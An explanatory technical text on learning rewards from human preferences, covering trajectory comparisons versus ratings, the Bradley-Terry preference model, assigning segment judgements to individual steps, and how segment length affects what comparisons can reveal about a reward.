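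A person comparing two trajectories doesn't need a scale, because they only have to judge which is better. But each answer carries little information. If one robot wastes eight steps and another wastes twenty, a person will prefer the first, and the record won't show that both were bad or how much worse the second was. The person also has to watch two runs to give one answer.

### From whole runs to short clips

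Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag built a method on such comparisons in 2011 and refined it in *APRIL* the next year. The program shows the expert one run, and the expert ranks it against the best run so far. The program then updates its model of the expert's preferences and chooses a new policy to show. It describes each run by the fraction of time the robot spent in each of a set of "sensorimotor states", which are groups of similar sensor and motor readings. A run's score is a weighted sum of these fractions. The program fits the weights by keeping them small while penalising each comparison in which the preferred run doesn't outscore the other by at least 1.

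Take the five cells of the corridor as the sensorimotor states, and suppose an expert prefers the run 2, 3, 4 to the run 2, 1, 2, 3, 4. The preferred run spends a third of its time in each of cells 2, 3 and 4. The other run spends two fifths of its time in cell 2 and a fifth in each of cells 1, 3 and 4. The smallest weights that give the preferred run a margin of 1 are:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
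|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | −2.5 | −0.83 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

One answer has produced a sensible preference for the right-hand side of the corridor, but it has also ranked cell 0, the farthest from the goal, above cells 1 and 2, only because neither run visited cell 0. Akrour and colleagues were mainly concerned with the opposite problem, that a weight of zero gives the agent no reason to explore new states. *APRIL* therefore considers all the weights that fit the expert's answers instead of a single set. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy for driving an underpowered car up a hill and for a simulated cancer treatment.

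Ranking trajectories is closely related to learning from demonstrations. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) restated inverse reinforcement learning as a way of finding out what someone prefers. On this view, a demonstration is evidence that the demonstrator prefers that trajectory to the others they could have produced. But a demonstrator must provide a very good trajectory to begin with, while the expert in *APRIL* only judges trajectories that the agent produces.

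In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli proposed asking an expert to compare short runs of two policies from the same state instead of whole trajectories. The shared start makes the comparison fair, but it requires putting the environment into a chosen state, which is easy in many simulators and difficult with a physical robot. Wilson and colleagues assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the run closer to it. Their experiments simulated the expert's answers using this assumption, so they couldn't show whether real people judge this way.

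In 2017, Christiano and colleagues kept the short runs but dropped the shared start, the target policy and the hand-made features. They trained a neural network to learn the reward directly from observations and actions. Using short runs mattered as much as changing the model. Their experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as those of Akrour and colleagues, but less than ten times as much human time.

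### The 2017 experiments

While the agent played and learned from the predicted rewards, the program sent pairs of clips from the agent's recent play to a person and refitted the reward model to all the answers so far, or on Atari to the last 3,000. The people were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and they played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. For each pair, they chose the clip in which better things happened, marked a tie, or answered that they couldn't tell. If they couldn't tell, the program discarded the pair.

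Christiano and colleagues also told the contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, for example whether it had more lives left, so that a lucky starting point would not decide the comparison. To keep the reward model from basing its predictions on the score, they covered each game's score display with a black rectangle.

Each comparison took a person 3 to 5 seconds on average, and a whole experiment took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. On Atari, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of a 50-million-step training run. The reward model supplied the reward for the remaining steps.

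The first test used eight simulated robot tasks with known reward functions, which the agent never saw. With 700 human comparisons, the agent nearly matched one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, the agent did slightly better than one trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be easier to learn from because it also gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Depending on the task, a human comparison ranged from half as useful to just as useful as one from the program. On the Ant task, though, which uses a robot with several legs, human comparisons worked better than the program's. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided learning better than the small bonus for standing in the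 hand-written reward.

Results on the seven Atari games were more mixed. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, they got near that level but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot without reaching it. Human answers usually worked about as well as an equal number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as a set of simulated answers 40% smaller. On Qbert, an agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human answers beat the one trained on the true reward. The game gives points for overtaking, which an agent rarely manages by random exploration, but people also rewarded progress towards overtaking.

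The method was meant for tasks with no known reward, and the best-known example is a backflip. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot could flip, land upright and repeat. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an agent in the driving game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, as they did on two of the eight robot tasks. The human-feedback curves for the robot tasks come from single training runs, so small gaps between the results from human and simulated comparisons are weak evidence of a real difference.

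Human time was no longer the main obstacle. Five hours of judging cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing for one Atari run.

### Is comparing better than scoring?

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. They gave no figures for this, but they did measure how well a reward model learns from each kind of answer when the answers contain no errors. In one version, a program compared two segments by their true rewards. In the other, it gave each segment's exact total reward, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. On Atari, the two often gave quite different results, but neither was consistently better.

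The robot result is surprising because the exact totals of two segments show both which is higher and by how much. The likely cause is that the reward model minimised the squared error of its predictions, and the totals varied widely in size. For example, most segments might have totals between 0 and 10, and a few might have totals near 1,000. A 5% error on a large total is about 50, which adds about 2,500 to the squared error, while an error of 5 on a small total adds 25. The model can then reduce its loss most by predicting the few large totals accurately, even if it can't tell the ordinary segments apart. Comparisons avoid this problem because they depend only on which total is higher. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues had cut every reward to +1, 0 or −1, so the problem mostly disappeared and comparisons had no consistent advantage.

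This suggests that the advantage came from using only the order of the answers, which one can also do with ratings. Kharyal and colleagues designed such a method, R4. Their program takes one trajectory from each rating category, ranks them by the return that the reward model predicts, and penalises the squared difference between the ranks and the ratings. If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The loss depends on the order of the predicted returns and not on their size. (In practice the program uses a smoothed version of the ranks, because a true rank changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.)

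Ratings also give more orderings for the same viewing time. If a person watches 100 trajectories in pairs, they give 50 comparisons. If they instead rate each one and use five categories equally often, the ratings order 4,000 pairs. But many of these orderings repeat the same information, and real raters use the categories unevenly. Some of the eight participants put only one trajectory in a category.

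In simulated tests on six robot tasks, R4 was compared with three methods that learn from comparisons and an older rating method. An agent trained with R4 learned significantly faster than with any of the others on three tasks, and reached higher final returns on four. Each method got the same number of judgements, but a rating covers one trajectory and a comparison covers two, so the raters had half as much to watch. However, the ratings came from the true return and were perfectly consistent, unlike human ratings. R4 also differed from the other methods in how it chose segments and when it requested feedback, though removing these differences did little harm on two of the three tasks where Kharyal and colleagues tried it.

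Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran a broader simulation. In ten environments, they trained reward models on six kinds of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections of the agent's behaviour. Other kinds of feedback matched or surpassed comparisons across the environments. The best results generally came from scoring groups of similar states and actions, though such scores would be difficult to collect from people. When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, the reward models learned from ratings and from comparisons both became noticeably less accurate. Because they chose the size of these errors themselves and kept it similar for each kind of feedback, their results can't settle whether people make fewer mistakes when they compare, which was the original reason for asking them to.

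There is less evidence from people. Kharyal and colleagues trained agents on ratings from eight participants, and the agents did only slightly worse than with simulated ratings. The participants put their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but nobody in the study made comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues cite a direct contrast by White and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that people found rating less effortful than comparing and that rating led to greater success on the task. This goes against the assumption that comparing is easier, but the result may not hold for other tasks or interfaces. Kharyal and colleagues also cite a review of methods published between 2012 and 2024, which found that fewer than half had been tried with people other than their own authors.

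A middle course is to ask how much better one segment is than the other. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) replaced the either-or answer with a number between 0 and 1 and reported higher rewards on simulated robots. They used a simulated person and calculated the strength of each preference from the better segment's reward alone, so two excellent and almost equal segments counted as a strong preference, though a real person would probably call them nearly tied.

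People can also compare more than two segments at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested an interactive tool for comparing groups of behaviours against the usual pairwise method in a study with ten experts, with 21 minutes of feedback for each method. The group tool led to an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs, and produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. If the two methods were equally good, the group tool would still produce the better policy in at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time.

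## How does a judgement on a whole segment become a reward for each step?

A person who prefers one clip to another has judged dozens of steps at once without saying which ones mattered, but the agent needs a reward for every step. The usual solution is to assume the person adds up a hidden reward for each step and tends to prefer the clip with the higher sum. The program then searches for the rewards that best explain the person's choices.

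### From two sums to a probability

Christiano and colleagues store each answer as a triple $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$ of the two segments and a label. If the person prefers the first segment, $\mu(1) = 1$ and $\mu(2) = 0$. If they mark a tie, both values are ½.

The preference model turns the predicted rewards $\hat r$ into the probability of each answer. Writing $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of predicted rewards over a segment,

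$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Only the difference between the two sums matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. A difference of 1 in summed reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

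Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3.0 for the first clip and 1.5 for the second. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.82$.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one comparison is

$$\text{loss} = -\mu(1) \log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] - \mu(2) \log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1]$$

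If the person preferred the first clip, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If they preferred the second, it is −log 0.18, or 1.70. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.95. The loss for a tie is lowest when the two clips' reward sums are equal, so training on ties pulls the sums together.

The plain formula gives careless answers too much weight. If the sums differ by 10, it gives the unexpected answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and a loss of 10. One slip then adds as much to the total loss as fifty answers with a loss of 0.20 each. People make slips at a roughly constant rate, however obvious the right answer is, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The 0.82 becomes 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.79. Every answer then has a probability of at least 0.05, so the loss on a single comparison is at most 3.0.

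### What one comparison changes

The gradient of the loss shows how the program divides the credit. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two sums. The slope of $\hat P$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $\hat P(1 - \hat P)$, and substituting this into the derivative of the loss leaves only $\hat P - \mu(1)$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters is

$$\nabla\, \text{loss} = \big(\hat P - \mu(1)\big) \left[\sum_{t \in \sigma^1} \nabla \hat r(o_t, a_t) - \sum_{t \in \sigma^2} \nabla \hat r(o_t, a_t)\right]$$

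In the plain formula, the first factor measures how wrong the prediction was. In the example, its size is 0.18 if the person preferred the first clip and 0.82 if they preferred the second. The allowance for random answers changes this factor. The bracket has no weights, so every step in a segment counts the same.

The simplest reward model is a table with one number for each kind of step. One comparison raises the reward of every step in the preferred segment and lowers the reward of every step in the other, all by the same amount. If a kind of step occurs equally often in both segments, its reward doesn't change. If a robot stumbles and then recovers in the preferred segment, the stumble gains as much reward as the recovery.

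Only further comparisons can distinguish the two. Take three kinds of steps, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and segments of two steps each. Suppose people prefer $ab$ to $ac$ 73% of the time. The two sums share $a$, so they differ by $b - c$, and the formula gives $b - c = \log(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$. Suppose people also prefer $ab$ to $bc$ 88% of the time. These share $b$, so $a - c = \log(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$. So $a$ is worth about 1 more than $b$, although nobody has compared two segments that differ only in having $a$ in place of $b$. The model predicts that people will prefer $ac$ to $bc$ 73% of the time, which could be checked.

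The answers don't completely determine the rewards. Values of 2, 1 and 0 for $a$, $b$ and $c$ fit as well as 12, 11 and 10, because adding 10 to every step adds 20 to both sums. This offset doesn't change the agent's best policy if all episodes have the same length, but it can if the agent can end an episode early.

More comparisons don't always help us work out the reward for each step. Suppose steps $a$ and $b$ always occur together, and people prefer $ab$ to $cc$ 95% of the time. If the reward for $c$ is 0, the rewards for $a$ and $b$ must add up to about 3, but they could be 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1.5 each, however many such comparisons we collect.

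A neural network doesn't store a separate reward for each step, so raising the reward of one step also raises the reward of steps that the network represents similarly. This lets the reward model score steps nobody has judged. It also means that when the judgements don't determine how to divide a segment's reward among its steps, the division depends on the network's design and its random starting parameters.

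### Fitting the reward model in practice

Since the offset is arbitrary, Christiano and colleagues shift the predicted rewards to an average of zero. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, people's consistency set the scale, because an answer that 73% of people give corresponds to a difference of 1. When a program answers and always prefers the higher sum, larger rewards always fit the plain formula better, so the answers don't limit their size. Christiano and colleagues also rescale the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari, where the smaller number let them keep the training settings they used with the games' real rewards.

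The program trains three networks instead of one. For each network, it draws a sample of comparisons with replacement, the same size as the dataset, so some comparisons appear several times and others not at all. The networks therefore learn slightly different rewards. The program normalises each network's output before averaging the three, because otherwise the network with the largest outputs would dominate the average.

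Each network also has a held-out set, the fraction $1/e$ (about 37%) of the comparisons that it doesn't train on. Drawing with replacement misses the same share on average. A penalty on large parameters keeps the network from memorising the answers, and the program adjusts this penalty until the loss on the held-out comparisons is 1.1 to 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. A higher ratio suggests memorising, and a ratio near 1 suggests the penalty is too strong for the network to learn all it could.

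The predicted rewards change whenever the program refits the reward model, so Christiano and colleagues trained the agent with policy gradient methods, which still work when the reward changes.

### When the value of a step depends on earlier steps

So far, each reward has depended on a single step or, on Atari, on the last four frames. A sum of such rewards can still capture some preferences that seem to depend on the whole clip. For a task in which a robot arm reaches for a dot, Christiano and colleagues told their contractors that being near the dot for a while and far from it for a while was worse than staying at an intermediate distance. A sum can reproduce this preference if the reward falls increasingly fast with distance. With rewards of 0 for near, −1 for intermediate and −4 for far, a clip that is half near and half far averages −2 per step, which is worse than the −1 for staying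 at the intermediate distance.

A sum of single-step rewards can't express a preference that depends on history missing from the state. Early, Bewley and colleagues built small navigation tasks that involve such preferences in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022). In one, an agent must collect a key before it enters a treasure zone, but the state contains only the agent's position. The same step inside the zone earns a reward if the agent has the key and nothing if it doesn't. A reward is *non-Markovian* when it depends on more than the present state and action.

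Their model adds a hidden state $h$, a memory that changes at every step:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

The memory can represent a fact about the world, such as who has the key, or something about the person watching, such as a mood changed by earlier events. The program must learn the update rule $\delta$ as well as the reward. Early and colleagues use an *LSTM*, a type of neural network with a built-in memory.

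The models were trained on one label per trajectory, a score supplied by a program, and evaluated by the squared error of their predicted scores. On the key task, the memoryless model, which assigns each step a reward without considering earlier steps, had an error of 7.76, while the preferred LSTM had an error of 0.39. On every task, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the LSTM's error was as high as the memoryless model's error with perfect labels.

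When the reward depends on history, the agent can't tell from its position alone whether to head for the key or the treasure. Early and colleagues therefore added the LSTM's memory to the agent's state. Agents that received the true reward but not the hidden information did poorly.

Early and colleagues designed these tasks so that the memoryless model would fail. A programmer who knew about the key could have added it to the state, and an ordinary reward would then have been enough. The experiments therefore don't show how often real judgements depend on something missing from the state.

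Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, tried a related idea on comparisons that people had made. They changed both assumptions behind the sum. The reward for a step can depend on all the steps before it in the segment, and each step has an *importance weight* (unrelated to the weights that correct for an old policy), which depends on the whole segment, including what comes later. The segment's score is

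$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t(\sigma)\, \hat r(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t)$$

If the weights are all equal and the reward ignores history, this reduces to the standard model. Kim and colleagues compute both the weights and the rewards with a *transformer*, the type of network behind modern language models. They compared it with a per-step reward model and with an LSTM that gave every step equal weight. All three learned from the same 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset. The researchers then used an offline learning algorithm to train an agent on each reward. The scores below are averages for three groups of tasks. For mazes and locomotion, 100 is roughly expert level, and for manipulation the score is the success rate.

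| Reward used in training | Mazes | Locomotion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
| Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| LSTM | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Per-step | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |

The transformer's results are strongest in the mazes, where it beat the per-step model on all four. Most of the gap in locomotion comes from one of four datasets, on which the per-step model averaged 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30.3 across eight runs. The difference in manipulation is small.

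The weights also look sensible, since in the mazes they peaked when the agent turned towards the goal or flipped over. With 300 comparisons, a one-legged robot learned to do a double backflip from the transformer's rewards but not from the per-step model's. A single state doesn't show how many times the robot has turned in the air, so a reward based on single states can't distinguish the first rotation from the second.

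It is less clear that the transformer did better because people judge by history. It still performed strongly when a program answered the comparisons by adding up true per-step rewards, without using history. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer produces rewards that are easier to learn from. However, the two simpler models did worse with human answers than with the program's on some of the easier tasks. The researchers gave all the human answers themselves, and they often disagreed with the program, for instance because it ignored which way the agent was heading.

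The agent also never receives the importance weights. Its reward at each step is $\hat r$ alone, so a step that the transformer weights heavily when comparing segments gets no extra weight when the agent learns. Unlike the agents of Early and colleagues, the agents in the main experiments had no memory of the history on which their reward depended.

### Should the agent use single-step estimates at all?

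*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem comes from training a model on segments and then using it to score single steps. The loss constrains only the sums, so the model can rank segments well and still be wrong about each step. The paper calls this a distribution shift between training and use. The term is a little loose for its simpler network, which reads one step at a time in both cases, but errors that cancel out within a sum no longer cancel when each step is scored alone.

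Their remedy is to keep using the sums. Following Knox and colleagues, they fit advantages instead of rewards, with the same Bradley-Terry formula. The agent then learns by imitating the segments in a fixed dataset, and it imitates good segments more strongly. Every action in a segment gets the weight

$$w(\sigma) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_t \hat A(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

If a two-step segment has a total advantage of 2, the model might split it as 2 and 0 or as 0 and 2, and the comparisons can't determine which is correct. With $\lambda = 1$, weighting each action by its own advantage would give weights of 7.4 and 1 for the first split, and 1 and 7.4 for the second. PAWS gives both actions a weight of 7.4 in either case, so the arbitrary split doesn't affect the weights.

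$\lambda$ sets how selective the imitation is. With a very small $\lambda$, the agent copies only the few best segments, while with a very large one it copies all segments equally, including the bad ones. PAWS chooses $\lambda$ so that the effective size of the weighted dataset is a set share of its actual size, 10% in the main tests. It estimates the effective size with the same rule of thumb used to judge how useful old rollouts are for a new policy.

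Taranovic and colleagues tested this on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or inserting a peg. They trained the same two kinds of network and changed only whether the weights came from segments or single steps. These are the average success rates, with plain imitation of the whole dataset for comparison:

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Segment weights, simple network | 51% | 78% |
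| Segment weights, transformer | 52% | 78% |
| Single-step weights, simple network | 40% | 67% |
| Single-step weights, transformer | 44% | 63% |
| Plain imitation, no preferences | 46% | 57% |

With 50 comparisons, an agent that used single-step advantages did worse than one that ignored people's preferences. The choice of network made little difference with segment weights. Taranovic and colleagues also ran the Preference Transformer, which reached 73.5% with 500 comparisons, while a method with a simpler per-step model and the same offline algorithm reached 70.7%. That gap is far smaller than the one in the mazes.

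Two further tests support their explanation. In the first, they trained the transformer once on segments of 64 steps, then cut the segments into shorter pieces before updating the policy. Success fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8. In the second, they varied the length of the compared segments while keeping the amount of data about the same. The two methods are identical for segments of one step. Single-step weights did much worse as the segments got longer, with most of the drop occurring by a length of about 16, while segment weights were far more stable.

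PAWS mostly works without determining which steps mattered. Taranovic and colleagues measured how closely each trained policy's ranking of actions within a segment matched an expert policy's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement averaged 0.22 with segment weights, which is low but better than the 0.05 with single-step weights. On one task, agreement with segment weights was −0.26.

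The dataset also suited the method. Each segment came from one of four policies, ranging from poor to expert, so its actions tended to be all good or all bad, and weighting them equally did little harm. Taranovic and colleagues argue that such data is realistic when operators of different skill control a robot, but say that single-step weights would probably do better if good and bad actions were mixed at random within a segment. A person learning a task may well produce such mixed segments, with a clumsy start and a good finish.

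A program generated most of the preferences using the expert policy's own action probabilities. In a smaller test, ten people outside the research team each made 50 comparisons on each of two tasks. On the door task, PAWS with the simple network succeeded 86.0% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the Preference Transformer and 73.6% for plain imitation. On the button-pressing task, the best version of PAWS reached 57.2% and the Preference Transformer 55.2%, a difference well within the error of either figure. The human test didn't include PAWS with single-step weights, so the direct evidence against per-step estimates comes only from simulated preferences.

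PAWS also gives up an advantage of a per-step reward, which lets an agent explore and find behaviour that isn't in any recorded segment, as the backflipping robot did. An agent that imitates a fixed dataset can't do this, though Taranovic and colleagues say one could collect new segments during training. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) drops the intermediate model entirely and trains the policy directly on segment comparisons.

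### Asking people for their reasons

The person who made the comparison often knows what mattered, so researchers can ask them. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons between clips of a simulated vehicle driving off-road to a goal. The two clips in each pair had the same start, goal and obstacles. People chose a clip and ticked one or more reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

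The reward model reads measurements of each step, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and converts them into an internal representation. One output of the network uses this to predict the step's reward, and another uses its average over the clip to predict which reasons the person ticked. The training loss has three parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{preference}} + 0.2\,\text{loss}_{\text{reason}} + 0.001\,\text{loss}_{\text{regularisation}}$$

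The reasons affect the reward only through the shared representation. If people often tick "safe clearance", the network has to represent clearance well, which makes it easier to base the reward on clearance. But the label doesn't mark when in the clip the vehicle kept a safe distance, so it helps more with identifying what mattered than with identifying which steps mattered.

The third part acts directly on the reward for each step, penalising large rewards and sudden changes between neighbouring steps. Suppose the rewards for three steps must add up to 3. Rewards of 3, 0 and 0 have squares adding up to 9 and one jump of 3, while rewards of 1, 1 and 1 have squares adding up to 3 and no jumps. The preference loss is the same for both, apart from the effect of any discount, so the penalty favours the even split. This relies on a guess that rewards are spread fairly evenly across steps, which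 would be a bad guess for a task in which a single moment decides the outcome.

Nayak and colleagues added the learned reward to an ordinary task reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, and trained a policy on the total. Three people then compared the resulting trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision and, in brackets, how often the three people preferred the policy's trajectory:

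| Training of the reward model | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% (33.1%) | 65.0% (23.1%) |
| With reasons | 73.3% (65.4%) | 68.3% (66.6%) |
| With regularisation | 75.0% (68.3%) | 81.7% (81.8%) |
| With both | 78.3% (67.2%) | 73.3% (80.0%) |

Without regularisation, adding reasons raised the success rate at both weights. Regularisation alone, which needs no extra work from people, did better than reasons alone at both weights, and adding reasons to regularisation lowered the success rate at the higher weight. In a separate comparison, a policy trained on the task reward alone succeeded in 67.5% of runs, so a reward learned from preferences alone seems to have added nothing to success.

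These differences are uncertain because Nayak and colleagues describe 30 rollouts for each method, which would give a success rate near 75% a standard error of about 8 percentage points. People's judgements are harder to dismiss, because both additions at least roughly doubled how often they preferred the policy. All the reward models learned from the same 350 comparisons, so they differed in how they set the rewards that the comparisons left undetermined.

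## How long should the compared segments be?

Comparing single steps would avoid having to divide a judgement among the steps of a clip. With a longer clip, it is less clear how much each step contributed to the judgement, but the person has more to judge by. Researchers have tried lengths from one frame to a complete run, and the best length depends a good deal on the kind of answer the person gives.

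### Single frames and clips

Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for their simulated robots on comparisons of single frames, the shortest possible segment. Their usual segments were 1.5-second clips, which last 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot. A program answered 700 comparisons in each case. The agents' performance differed a lot between the two, and the researchers concluded that single frames would need many more comparisons to match the clips. They didn't run the test on Atari, where the reward model takes several frames at once as input.

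In general, longer clips were much more helpful per comparison but much less helpful per frame. Each comparison produces one answer, whatever the clip length. A person who views 3,000 steps can make 1,500 comparisons of single steps or 60 comparisons of 25-step clips. Each of the 60 improves the reward model more than a single-step comparison does, but not 25 times as much.

People took a while just to understand the situation in a short clip, so judging time wasn't proportional to the number of frames. If it had been, very short clips would have been the better choice. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with length. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried to use the shortest clip length for which judging time was linear.

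To see why this rule is sensible, suppose that any comparison takes at least 3 seconds, and that clips longer than 1.5 seconds take 2 seconds to judge per second of clip. Cutting a clip from 1.5 seconds to half a second saves no time and loses information. Extending it to 3 seconds doubles the judging time but less than doubles the information. The best length is then 1.5 seconds, the longest clip that can be judged in the minimum time.

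The single-frame test probably understates the advantage of clips, because a program that knows the true reward can always tell which of two frames is better, while a person who sees a robot in mid-stride may not know whether it is about to fall. But a model trained on long clips can score short stretches of behaviour poorly. Taranovic and colleagues' agents did worse when a model trained on 64-step segments was used to score shorter ones.

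Complete runs take far longer to compare than clips. In the user study for *FARPLS* (2024), a system for labelling robot trajectories, people compared 115 pairs of pick-and-place runs in sessions of 90 to 120 minutes. That is 47 to 63 seconds per pair, including instructions and loading, compared with 3 to 5 seconds per pair for the clips used by Christiano and colleagues.

### What complete runs hide

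Even with unlimited time, comparisons of complete runs can't fully determine the reward. To see why, give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and add the change in potential to the reward for each step:

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When we add up the extra terms over a run, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum *telescopes* to the end points:

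$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Two runs with the same start and end therefore gain the same amount. The difference between their returns stays the same, and so does the probability that a person prefers one of them. (With a discount factor, the extra term is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ and the discounted sum is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The potential at the end must then be zero, or runs of different lengths would gain different amounts.)

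In the corridor, let the potential be minus the number of cells to the goal, which makes it −2 in cell 2 and 0 at the goal. The table compares the original reward with the new one:

| | Original reward | Reward with potential |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the right | −1 | 0 |
| Move that fails | −1 | −1 |
| Move to the left | −1 | −2 |
| Whole run 2, 3, 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Whole run 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 | −4 | −2 |

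Every complete run starts in cell 2 and ends in cell 4, so every return rises by exactly 2. The short run's return is 2 higher than the long run's under either reward, so the model predicts that people will prefer the short run 88% of the time. However many complete runs people compare, their answers can't show whether the reward penalizes every step equally or penalizes moving left most.

Comparing two short segments can distinguish the original reward from the new one. Under the original reward, (2, right, 3) and (2, left, 1) both score −1, so the model predicts an even split. Under the new reward, they score 0 and −2, so the model predicts that 88% of answers will favour the move to the right. Both predictions assume that people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards.

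Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what each kind of comparison can determine about the reward. Comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward except for a potential that is equal in all starting states and the rewards of steps the agent can never reach. Comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every step that is possible in the environment.

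The result for fragments makes the strong assumptions that people make infinitely many comparisons and that their errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The errors are useful because perfectly consistent answers would show only the order of the fragments. The fragments can also have any length, including zero, so a person can show whether a single step is worth more than nothing by comparing it with no steps at all.

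Comparing clips of equal length may not show whether an extra step is good or bad. Knox and colleagues faced this problem because both segments in each of their first pairs had the same number of steps before the end of the episode. They then added pairs in which the two segments ended at different times.

Comparing equal-length clips can still isolate single steps in principle. If we slide a 25-step clip one step along a run, the old and new clips share 24 steps, so the difference between their total rewards depends only on the step that dropped out and the step that came in. In practice, a person would see two almost identical clips and probably call them a tie.

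The difference between the two rewards matters, even though going right is the best policy in the corridor under either, because an agent has to find that policy by learning from the rewards of individual steps. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that rewards that differ by a potential always have the same best policy, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, but the theorem doesn't cover how an agent learns that policy.

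*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The potential falls with distance from the goal and is zero wherever an episode ends, including in the lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earns an extra reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so the lava is never the best choice. PPO, however, learns from single rewards and short sums of rewards. Comparisons of complete runs couldn't rule out this reward, so a reward model trained only on such runs could learn something like it.

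### Rating each segment separately

Du, Winnicki and colleagues studied segment length mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025). They split an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments, and the agent receives one rating for each. These are ratings of single segments, not comparisons of pairs. The cost of learning is the agent's total shortfall: for each episode, the best policy's expected return minus that of the policy the agent used, added up over all episodes. (Their word for this total is "regret", which work on human preferences also uses for something else.)

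In the first version, the rating is a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The probability of a thumbs up is $1/(1 + e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the sum of the segment's rewards. If no single reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, the bound on the total shortfall contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

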